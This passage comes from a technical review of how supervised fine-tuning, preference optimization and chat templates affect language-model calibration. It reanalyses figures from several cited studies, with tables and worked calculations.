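Accuracy may not have fallen at all, though. In the paper's breakdown by dataset, Llama 3.1's accuracy rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. No average of 32.1% and 48.6% can equal the 55.3% in the main results, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or contain mistakes. Other evidence shows that calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU with the same plain prompt. Accuracy and ECE both rose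 from base to instruct in every pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.8% and ECE, counted over all four options, from 0.066 to 0.118.

### The rise at each stage

The results for the two checkpoint series can separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization, which these pairs can't do. Entropy and margin here are averages for the first token of the answer.

| Series | Stage | Confident errors | Share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy | Margin |
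|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 186 | 0.84% | 6% | 3.148 | 1.586 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 13 | 0.06% | 14% | 1.981 | 1.466 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 655 | 2.99% | 17% | 0.698 | 3.847 |
| Tülu 3 | Base | 63 | 0.28% | 4% | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| Tülu 3 | SFT | 258 | 1.16% | 8% | 2.818 | 1.465 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 12% | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| Tülu 3 | RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 13% | 1.936 | 2.024 |

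In the Tülu 3 series, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, every stage made the rate worse. The final RLVR model's rate of 3.83% is 13.7 times the base model's and 37% above the DPO model's. Each stage's share of the rise depends on how it is calculated. Because the stages multiply the count by different factors, the last column gives each stage's share of the logarithm of the total increase.

| Stage | Errors added | Share of the absolute rise | Factor | Share of the relative rise |
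|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 195 | 25% | 4.1 | 54% |
| DPO | 363 | 46% | 2.4 | 34% |
| RLVR | 231 | 29% | 1.4 | 12% |

DPO added the most errors, while SFT multiplied them by the largest factor. SFT raised the share of confident answers that were wrong by 3.9 percentage points, DPO by 3.5 and RLVR by 1.9. The ranking of the stages in these seven rows therefore depends on the measure, but neither SFT's nor DPO's contribution is small on any of the three.

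In Tülu 3, SFT and DPO each lowered entropy and widened the margin, so the idea that SFT does the first and DPO the second fits only loosely. SFT accounts for 48% of the total fall in entropy and DPO for 40%. SFT accounts for 27% of the rise in the margin, DPO for 40%, and RLVR for the remaining third.

In Zephyr, both stages appear to contribute much more clearly. SFT lowered first-token entropy by 1.17 and slightly reduced the margin, and DPO then raised the margin from 1.47 to 3.85. However, these figures may reflect how the model opens a reply rather than how sure it is of a fact, because the SFT and DPO models often replied in whole sentences, which often start with a word like "The". Wrong answers averaged 3.2 tokens in the base model, 12.5 after SFT and 40.9 after DPO. Tülu 3's first-token figures are easier to compare because its wrong answers averaged between 2.6 and 3.5 tokens at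 every stage.

Length also distorts the Zephyr counts. A 3.2-token answer reaches a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 only if the whole answer has a probability of at least $0.95^{3.2}$, or 0.85. For a 40.9-token answer, 0.12 is enough. A reply padded with predictable words can therefore count as confident even if the model would rarely produce it in full. Less predictable padding has the opposite effect, which is how Huang and colleagues explain why confident errors almost vanished after SFT. When they lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model had 1,473 such errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model. Because SFT cut confident errors by 93% at the 0.95 threshold but raised them by 10% at 0.80, the Zephyr counts can't show how much each stage contributed.

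### Counts above a threshold

Even when answers have the same length, counting those with confidence above 0.95 can exaggerate a modest change in confidence. Suppose the log-odds of a model's confidence in 10,000 wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. Suppose also that two training stages each raise every answer's log-odds by 0.5.

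| | Average confidence | Answers at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 16 |
| After one stage | 60% | 73 |
| After both stages | 70% | 259 |

Confidence rose by 20 points, and the count of answers became 16 times as large. Both stages raised confidence by the same amount, but the earlier one multiplied the count by more (4.5 against 3.6), while the later one added more answers (186 against 57). SFT and DPO, the earlier and later stages in Tülu 3, show the same pattern. The Tülu 3 counts are therefore compatible with two stages that raised confidence by similar amounts, and the order of training could explain why SFT had the larger relative effect and DPO the larger absolute one.

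Ratios are also sensitive to the starting count because the base model makes so few confident errors. Different parts of the paper report 38, 23 or 63 such errors for the Llama 3.1 base model. If the correct count for the start of the Tülu 3 series were 23, SFT would have multiplied it by 11 instead of 4, but SFT's share of the absolute rise would only go from 25% to 28%.

Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy or ECE for the separate stages, so it's unclear from their study whether ECE would rank SFT and DPO in the same way. The ECE figures for base and instruct models don't settle this. The threshold counts aren't a substitute for ECE either, because the two moved in opposite directions in another of the paper's experiments.

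### Capping the margin

In that experiment, Huang and colleagues tested their explanation of what DPO does by changing its loss. Their version stops rewarding the model once the margin $\Delta$ between the preferred and rejected responses reaches a cap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 + e^{-\min(\Delta,\; m(x))}\bigr)\bigr], \qquad m(x) = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\log |V|}\right).$$

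$H_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and lower when it is unsure. Once a pair's margin exceeds the cap, the pair has no further effect on training. If growing margins cause confident errors, the cap should prevent them.

The main test started from Mistral 7B Instruct and used 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to ten passes over them.

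| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The cap cut confident errors by 35.3% after eight passes but by only 2.4% after one. Under ordinary DPO, the logit margin on the test questions grew from 3.61 to 4.51 over ten passes, while under the cap it never went above 3.78. These results support the claim that DPO can produce confident errors by widening the margin.

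Two further results support this. Without the cap, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05, which lets the model move further from its reference, raised the margin from 3.79 to 4.07 and confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701. With the cap, confident errors stayed between 1,591 and 1,599. In Qwen3 8B, where DPO didn't widen the margin much, the cap made no useful difference.

The ECE results support the explanation less well. Under the cap, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363, while accuracy stayed at 47.6% and the number of confident errors fell. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from 75.5% to 83.9% while the logit margin barely grew, so something other than the first-token margin must have been raising confidence.

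The comparison with ordinary DPO is just as problematic, because the cap did not make the model less confident overall. After ten passes, the capped model's ECE was 0.047 lower and its accuracy 4.7 points higher, but on the same assumption, both models had an average confidence of 83.9%. The cap preserved accuracy and kept wrong answers below the 0.95 line.

The experiment is also a poor guide to how much DPO contributes in a normal recipe. Mistral 7B Instruct already made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so most of the errors in the table came from the model's earlier training. Ten passes over 3,000 pairs is also an unusual way to run DPO. In runs that started from SFT models and made a single pass, the cap reduced confident errors from 1,180 to 1,118 in a Mistral model and from 102 to 91 in a Llama model.

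Huang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network by converting each layer's activations into next-token probabilities. The margin behind a confident answer stays near zero through most of the layers and grows in about the last 15%. The few confident errors that base models make develop the same way, so this finding shows where high confidence forms but not what training changed.

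Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether changes to entropy neurons explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. These neurons barely favour any particular token but can scale down all the logits, which makes the model less certain, so altering them could change confidence across all of the model's predictions. They found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference.

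### Entropy and diversity in other series

Other researchers have measured how much each stage narrows a model's output, but not how it affects calibration. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy averaged over the tokens of a response. They used a story-writing task and tested two OLMo 2 models and a series from the RLHFlow project that includes a DPO model and a PPO model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had OLMo 3 models write 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. OLMo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

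| Series | Measure | SFT | Preference stage | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | not reported |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | not reported |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 4.05 → 2.35 | 2.35 → 2.17 (DPO or PPO) | none |
| OLMo 3 Think | Diversity, in % of the base model's | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Diversity, in % of the base model's | −38 | −23 | −5 |

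Both SFT and the preference stage narrowed the output in every series. SFT usually had the larger effect, but DPO did in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, also found that the output of OLMo 2 7B narrowed at every step from base to SFT, DPO and RLVR. They used a different measure, based on how well a base model can predict one response given the others.

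The RLHFlow result is relevant to whether DPO and PPO should be treated alike. Both started from the same SFT model and ended at a branching factor of 2.17. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's own outputs kept more of the original breadth. Yang and colleagues call this a case study of one pipeline, not a ranking of methods.

In OLMo 3 Think, SFT removed 62% of the diversity, leaving little for preference optimization to remove. DPO slightly increased diversity in three mathematics and coding tasks. The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because, as Karouzos and colleagues note, Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. Its 38% loss is the net loss after further SFT restored some of the diversity that Think SFT had removed.

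These results support the idea that both stages concentrate probability, but a narrower distribution is overconfident only if accuracy hasn't risen to match. Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

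## Whether the answer depends on what the model was tuned on

Studies that disagree about whether SFT harms calibration usually use different tuning data. Zhu et al. and Huang et al. (in the work on label smoothing) tuned base models on general instructions, tested them on MMLU, and usually saw calibration get worse. Researchers who report that SFT improves calibration have mostly tuned models on the tasks they tested or closely related ones. Both results could be right, because cross-entropy favours calibrated probabilities only on data like the training data.

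The tuning data can affect calibration. In experiments by Parikh and colleagues, the SFT model had an ECE of 39.8% on RewardBench 2 after tuning on MMLU, and 21.7% after tuning on RewardBench 2 itself.

Many tests that researchers call "out-of-domain" are only partly new to the model, because they use new questions in a familiar format. The model may already have learned from its tuning data what confidence to assign to answers in that format.

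### Three training methods on the same data

The strongest result in favour of SFT comes from *Know When You're Wrong*, in which Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released chat model, with SFT, GRPO and DPO. They used 5,000 training examples from each of the seven tasks they tested on. In four of the tasks, the answer is a label: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting articles by topic) and HellaSwag. The others are GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without supporting documents.

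For the label tasks, confidence was the renormalized probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included such questions.

The table gives averages over the seven tasks. AUROC, also called ROC-AUC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

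| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT removed almost four fifths of the calibration error. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both methods on all seven tasks. AUROC hardly changed under GRPO. It fell under DPO almost entirely because of GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks went from 0.812 to 0.811.

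Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy, and their figures support this. For each task, they sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and reported each group's accuracy and confidence. Averages for the four label tasks can be calculated from these figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 82.0% | 98.5% | 0.165 |
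| After SFT | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.022 |
| After GRPO | 85.5% | 99.4% | 0.139 |
| After DPO | 87.5% | 99.4% | 0.120 |

SFT lowered mean confidence by ten points, while GRPO and DPO raised it by about one. GRPO and DPO had little room to raise it further. According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as the last step of training, and the resulting model was close to certain of nearly everything. The experiment shows that SFT on the tested tasks can correct a chat model's overconfidence and that GRPO and DPO on the same tasks don't. It can't show how much GRPO or DPO would worsen the calibration of a model that was still well calibrated.

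### Why tuning on the test tasks helps only SFT

In this experiment the training signal applies directly to the tested answers, so the argument from objectives doesn't depend on any assumption about generalization. Take a group of four-option questions that the model can't tell apart, where option A is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which is calibrated.

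For DPO, Xie and colleagues paired the right label with a randomly chosen wrong one. Among the pairs that consist of A and B, A is the preferred answer in seven out of eight. The loss on those pairs is lowest when

$$\Delta = \beta \times (\text{shift in the log-odds of A over B}) = \log\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.95.$$

They used $\beta = 0.05$, so the log-odds have to shift by about 39, which multiplies the odds of A over B by almost $10^{17}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gave all four letters the same probability, the loss would be lowest when the model gave A a probability of exactly 0.7 and each other letter 0.1. So DPO on correct labels can have a calibrated optimum, but not at the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use.

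GRPO has the same problem. A earns an average reward of 0.7, B earns 0.1, and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.001. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty implies that the log-odds of A over B should shift by $0.6/0.001 = 600$. Including the test tasks in the training data therefore gives SFT a calibrated target, but the targets for DPO and GRPO are close to certainty.

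Some training details limit how far the comparison applies to chat recipes. The rewards and preferences were based only on whether an answer was correct, not on which response a person or another model preferred. In the GSM8K and TriviaQA pairs, the rejected response was an empty string. The three methods also processed unequal amounts of data. Each ran for 1,600 steps with a batch size of 32, but a DPO batch held only 16 pairs, so SFT processed 51,200 examples and DPO 25,600 pairs.

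The SFT data were also unusual, because Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers for GSM8K and TriviaQA. When they instead used the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K, accuracy on that test fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

The training data in Xie and colleagues' study covered every test task and even the format in which the model judged its own answers. They limit their theoretical claim about SFT to training data that are "representative of the true task distribution", and they warn that the confidence estimates may be unreliable on other kinds of question. Their results don't rule out that SFT on general instructions seriously damages calibration.

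### From three question sets to a fourth

Xiao and colleagues tested their repair method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, on held-out questions from the three datasets used for tuning (MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA) and on ARC-Challenge, which was not used for tuning. The table shows the results for all four models.

| Model | ECE, trained question sets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
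|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 75.7% → 78.6% |

On average, ECE fell by 73% on the trained question sets and by 64% on ARC-Challenge, so most of the improvement carried over. Vicuna's improvement on ARC-Challenge may come from better answers alone, because its accuracy rose by 9.4 points while its ECE fell by only 5.2. In the other three models, ECE fell by more than accuracy rose, which suggests that they became less confident.

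The OLMo figures are less certain than they look. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the calculation with 14 bins instead of ten, OLMo's ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.091 to 0.057. Changing the number of bins seldom makes that much difference.

The ARC-Challenge questions are new to the model, but they have four lettered options, like the training questions, and cover school science, as OpenBookQA does. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this kind of tuning teaches the model "patterns rather than knowledge", since accuracy on the trained question sets hardly changes. If the pattern is how confident to be when answering with a letter, it should carry over to any test in that format. The result is not evidence that it would carry over to a test in a different format.

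Vicuna 7B v1.5 shows how much the tuning data can matter. After SFT on conversations, its ECE was 0.142, though an unknown part of that error may come from its base model, Llama 2. Further SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced the ECE to 0.038. LMSYS's model card confirms that the released model had only supervised instruction tuning, although *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work of Xiao and colleagues, still lists it as trained with RLHF.

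### SFT and RLVR on related decisions

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) also tested models on datasets outside their training data. They compared SFT with RLVR (using GRPO) on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They call these "base" models, but they were released chat models and were already overconfident.

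One set of runs trained the models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and also tested them on OpenBookQA. The other trained them on 500 examples from OpenAI's content moderation dataset, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe", and also tested them on XSTest, which checks whether a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over the three models.

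| Test | In the training data? | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | yes | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA | no | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | yes | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| XSTest | no | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 |

SFT and GRPO each lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test. Better answers are enough to explain GRPO's improvement, because it raised average accuracy by more than it lowered ECE on all four tests. SFT made the models less confident. On OpenBookQA, it lowered ECE by 7.7 points but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

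The comparison confounds training method with reasoning, because the SFT models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues showed how much the reasoning matters by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a confidence close to 1. This supports their explanation that the final token merely repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. SFT on examples with written-out reasoning might leave a model just as overconfident by this measure, but they didn't test this.

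Their version of GRPO left out the KL penalty, so they tested whether its absence explained the poor calibration. Restoring it with a coefficient of 0.05 lowered the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 24.4% to 23.1%. The penalty can't be expected to help much more, because it keeps the trained model close to a reference model that is itself overconfident.

Neither of the additional tests was fully unseen. The OpenBookQA prompt has one fewer answer option than the CommonsenseQA prompt and includes a relevant fact, but is otherwise nearly identical. The two moderation datasets share the same prompt and pair of labels. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its test-set results, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well both methods perform.

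Most of one benefit of SFT disappeared even with this small step away from the training data. SFT raised average AUROC from 0.703 to 0.817 on OpenAI's moderation data, but only from 0.685 to 0.704 on XSTest. The models had become more cautious on XSTest, but their confidence was hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Overconfidence on a task in the training data

Tuning on the tested task doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used repeated attempts to judge whether Llama 3 8B already knew the answer to each OpenBookQA question. They then tuned the model on equal-sized datasets that ranged from all unknown questions to all known ones.

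The more known questions a dataset contained, the worse the tuned model's calibration was on the OpenBookQA test set. The same pattern held on ARC-Challenge and MathQA, which were not in the training data. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the model was tuned on unknown questions, but with known questions only, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while confidence kept increasing.

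This again looks like a mismatch between tuning data and test data, this time within a single task. A model that already knows the training questions gets nearly all of them right, so cross-entropy keeps pushing it toward certainty, even though it gets some of the test questions wrong. For SFT to calibrate a model, the training questions must be about as hard for it as the test questions, and not merely come from the same benchmark.

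However, dropping known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Keeping the known questions and penalizing overconfidence only on them worked better. Across several multiple-choice tasks, this gave Llama 3 8B an average ECE 65% lower than ordinary SFT did.

The benefit also varies by task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well a model's average token probability ranked its answers by quality, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After SFT, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.35 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 0.09 to 0.37 on a translation task. On GSM8K, it rose only from 0 to 0.02.

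### Confidence in mathematical reasoning

SFT is not always the better method on familiar kinds of problem. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. The SFT model learned from correct solutions written by a stronger teacher model. The RL model was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. In the third method, on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

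The study's confidence score for a token position is the average of $-\log p$ over the 20 most likely next tokens. It rises when the model assigns very low probability to most of these tokens. Because the score isn't a probability, it can't be used to compute ECE, so the study shows how well confidence ranks answers, not whether it is calibrated.

They used the score at three points. Before the model began to reason, they checked whether the score predicted which problems it would solve. During reasoning, they used it to abandon weak solutions early. Afterwards, they averaged it over each complete solution and chose the answer by a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions. The table covers the first and last uses, averaged over two years of the AIME competition, the AMC 2023 competition and MATH500.

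| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident on the problems it later failed. Once its solutions were complete, its confidence was the most useful of all. Selecting by confidence then raised the RL model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but lowered the SFT model's by the same amount.

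The SFT model did best when Li and colleagues abandoned weak solutions early. When they cut the number of tokens to 30% of the original, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, while the RL model's rose from 21.6% to 22.9%. These differences are imprecise because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

Training and testing both used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, so the tests didn't cover an unseen task. Li and colleagues don't report whether they looked for test problems in the training data.

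### Which disagreements remain

The most obvious contradiction between the studies disappears when tasks the model was tuned on are separated from unseen tasks. Xie et al., Xiao et al. and Yaldiz et al. found that SFT improved calibration on tasks in the training data or close to it. Zhu et al. and the label-smoothing studies found that SFT on general instructions usually harmed calibration on MMLU. Vicuna's two rounds of SFT suggest that both effects can occur in one model.

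The tuning data may not explain the whole difference, because the starting models also differed. The Llama 3.1 base model in the multilingual label-smoothing study started with an ECE of 0.020 on English questions, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 0.163. Tuning can hardly lower an ECE that is already near zero, or raise the confidence of a model that is already nearly always certain. A researcher could separate the two explanations by tuning a base model and its chat version, each once on general instructions and once on the tested tasks, and comparing the four results.

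Differences in tuning data don't explain several findings. Mukobi and colleagues tuned a base model on general instructions and its calibration on MMLU improved, so tuning doesn't always harm calibration on unseen tasks. The improvement is more likely due to their light tuning with LoRA. Wang and colleagues found overconfidence even on the task they had trained on. Li and colleagues found that RL was better than SFT at ranking complete mathematical solutions, and the data can't explain this because they trained both models on the same problems. The advantage may depend on the measure, since they averaged confidence over the whole solution, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues used only the final token.

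The distinction is also hard to apply to released chat models, because outsiders often can't inspect their tuning data. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4 9B without any further training and measured an ECE of 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.016 on HellaSwag. The model's developers may have found a tuning method that preserves calibration, or they may have tuned it on questions like these.

The dispute over preference optimization remains largely unresolved. Xie and colleagues (using GRPO and DPO) and Yaldiz and colleagues (using GRPO) rewarded correct answers on the test tasks or similar ones, and they started from models that were already overconfident. Measuring how much a normal preference stage adds to miscalibration on unseen tasks requires checkpoint series such as Zephyr and Tülu 3, where the SFT data and the preference data are both general.

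## How much of the damage comes from the prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. Researchers often test a chat model inside its template but give the base model plain text, so the two models differ in prompt as well as training. For example, Yang and colleagues applied official templates to the tuned models when they compared how much probability base and tuned models concentrate on a few tokens.

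In a checkpoint series, this practice can make SFT look worse than it is, because the template first appears at the SFT checkpoint and its effect is counted as part of SFT's. In the invented series, the overconfidence gap was 2 points in the base model, 11 after SFT and 16 after DPO. If the researcher used the template only for the last two models, and it added 4 points to each, the gaps with plain prompts throughout would be 2, 7 and 12. SFT would then have added 5 points, the same as DPO, instead of 9.

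### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A model can give an answer letter a low probability for two reasons. It may be unsure which option is right, or it may be likely to start its reply some other way, for instance with "Let's think step by step". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, call these answer uncertainty and format uncertainty. If every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has exactly one format $F$, then

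$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{\pi_\theta(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}.$$

Suppose a base model starts 20% of its replies with a letter, and 70% of those letters are A. The probability of A is then 0.14. If tuning makes the model always start with a letter and changes nothing else, the probability of A rises to 0.70. On questions where A is right 70% of the time, the base model looks badly underconfident and the tuned model perfectly calibrated, although both choose between the options in the same way. Dividing A's probability by the total for all the answer letters gives 0.70 for both models, so renormalized confidences are less affected by this problem. He and colleagues used each letter's probability among all tokens, without renormalizing.

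They used the opening bracket in answers like "(A)" to separate uncertainty about which answer is correct from uncertainty about whether to answer directly. The probability of the bracket measures how likely the model is to answer directly. When the prompt already includes the bracket, the letter probabilities mostly reflect uncertainty about the answer.

He et al. tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with the tuned models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on MMLU and six other tasks. Without solved examples, the base models were underconfident when answering with a bare letter because they assigned little probability to the letters. With five solved examples, they learned the format and were well calibrated. The examples made much less difference when the answer format included a bracket. The tuned models were overconfident in both formats, with or without examples.

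The tuned models received plain prompts in these tests, so a chat template can't have caused their overconfidence. In a separate MMLU test that laid the questions out as a conversation, accuracy and ECE with five solved examples were about the same as with plain prompts. Without examples, the tuned models were underconfident when answering with bare letters and overconfident with bracketed ones, so a small change in answer format can reverse a template's effect.

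He and colleagues also used the bracketed format, without solved examples, to follow the Zephyr and AlpacaFarm checkpoint series on MMLU. AlpacaFarm takes LLaMA-7B through SFT and then PPO, and confidence rose at both stages. In Zephyr, confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. Zephyr's SFT model was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of the Zephyr models is consistent with this. Preference optimization therefore raised confidence in both series without a template, while SFT raised it only in AlpacaFarm.

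### Training the format or the choice

He et al. suspected that tuning makes models overconfident because the same examples teach both how to reply and what to answer. To test this, they trained LLaMA-7B on a simple task that let them control the two separately. Each question named an English word, and the model had to pick the matching option. Before this training, the model got 70.3% of the questions right.

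They used three versions of SFT. The first counted the loss only on the opening bracket, the second only on the letter, and the third on both. The three versions of DPO differed in their preference pairs:

- **Format:** Both responses gave the same letter, but the preferred one had the form "(A)" and the rejected one "It's (A)".
- **Choice:** The responses had the same format but different letters.
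- **Mixed:** The responses differed in both format and letter.

Each scheme started directly from the base model and ran for 500 steps, using LoRA and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. He et al. then tested the models on MMLU, which was not used in training.

| Scheme | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, format | 63.5% | close to the base model with solved examples |
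| SFT, choice | 100% | overconfident |
| SFT, mixed | 100% | overconfident |
| DPO, format | 95.8% | close to the base model with solved examples |
| DPO, choice | 100% | the most overconfident |
| DPO, mixed | 99.95% | overconfident |

Training with either loss function harmed calibration when it taught the choice of letter, but not when it taught only the format. This is evidence against the idea that SFT protects calibration on unseen tasks just because it uses cross-entropy. The tuned models answered every question of an easy task correctly, so near-certainty was appropriate there, but they were also nearly certain on much harder questions in the same format.

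The experiment also gives some support to the view that preference optimization is to blame, because DPO on the choice of letter did more damage than SFT on the same choice. DPO had neither a lower learning rate than SFT nor an SFT model as its starting point, which makes the comparison unusually fair in one respect but departs from normal practice. The result is therefore better evidence about the two loss functions than about the stages of a typical training recipe. It also comes from one base model and one toy task, and He and colleagues show the MMLU results only in a bar chart.

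In the DPO scheme for format, both responses in each pair always contained the same letter, yet accuracy on the task rose from 70.3% to 95.8%. This may be because DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred response, including the letter after the bracket. The model did not become overconfident on MMLU, so learning to choose better answers on one task doesn't have to make a model overconfident on others.

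These schemes can't be applied directly to chat models, because an ordinary conversation doesn't have one token that marks the format and another that marks the answer. He and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

### Six models with and without the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of more recent base and instruct models using a plain prompt, then tested each instruct model again inside its chat template. The table shows ECE on MMLU, calculated over all four answer options.

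| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, template | Template's share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

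On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template raised it by another 2.7, so tuning alone accounted for about five sixths of the rise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of miscalibration and that the template makes it worse.

The models vary widely around the average. The 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 account for two thirds of the total rise from tuning. Without those two, tuning added 6.7 points on average and the template added 3.1. In both Llama models, the template mattered about as much as the tuning.

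The Llama result depends partly on the measure. Tuning worsened the 70-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 0.018, while the template worsened it by only 0.001. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.018 and 0.012.

The test also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests the researchers used 285 questions, or five from each MMLU subject. With so few questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and ECE is uncertain too. A template effect of two or three points in a single model may be mostly noise, though ECE rose in all six models.

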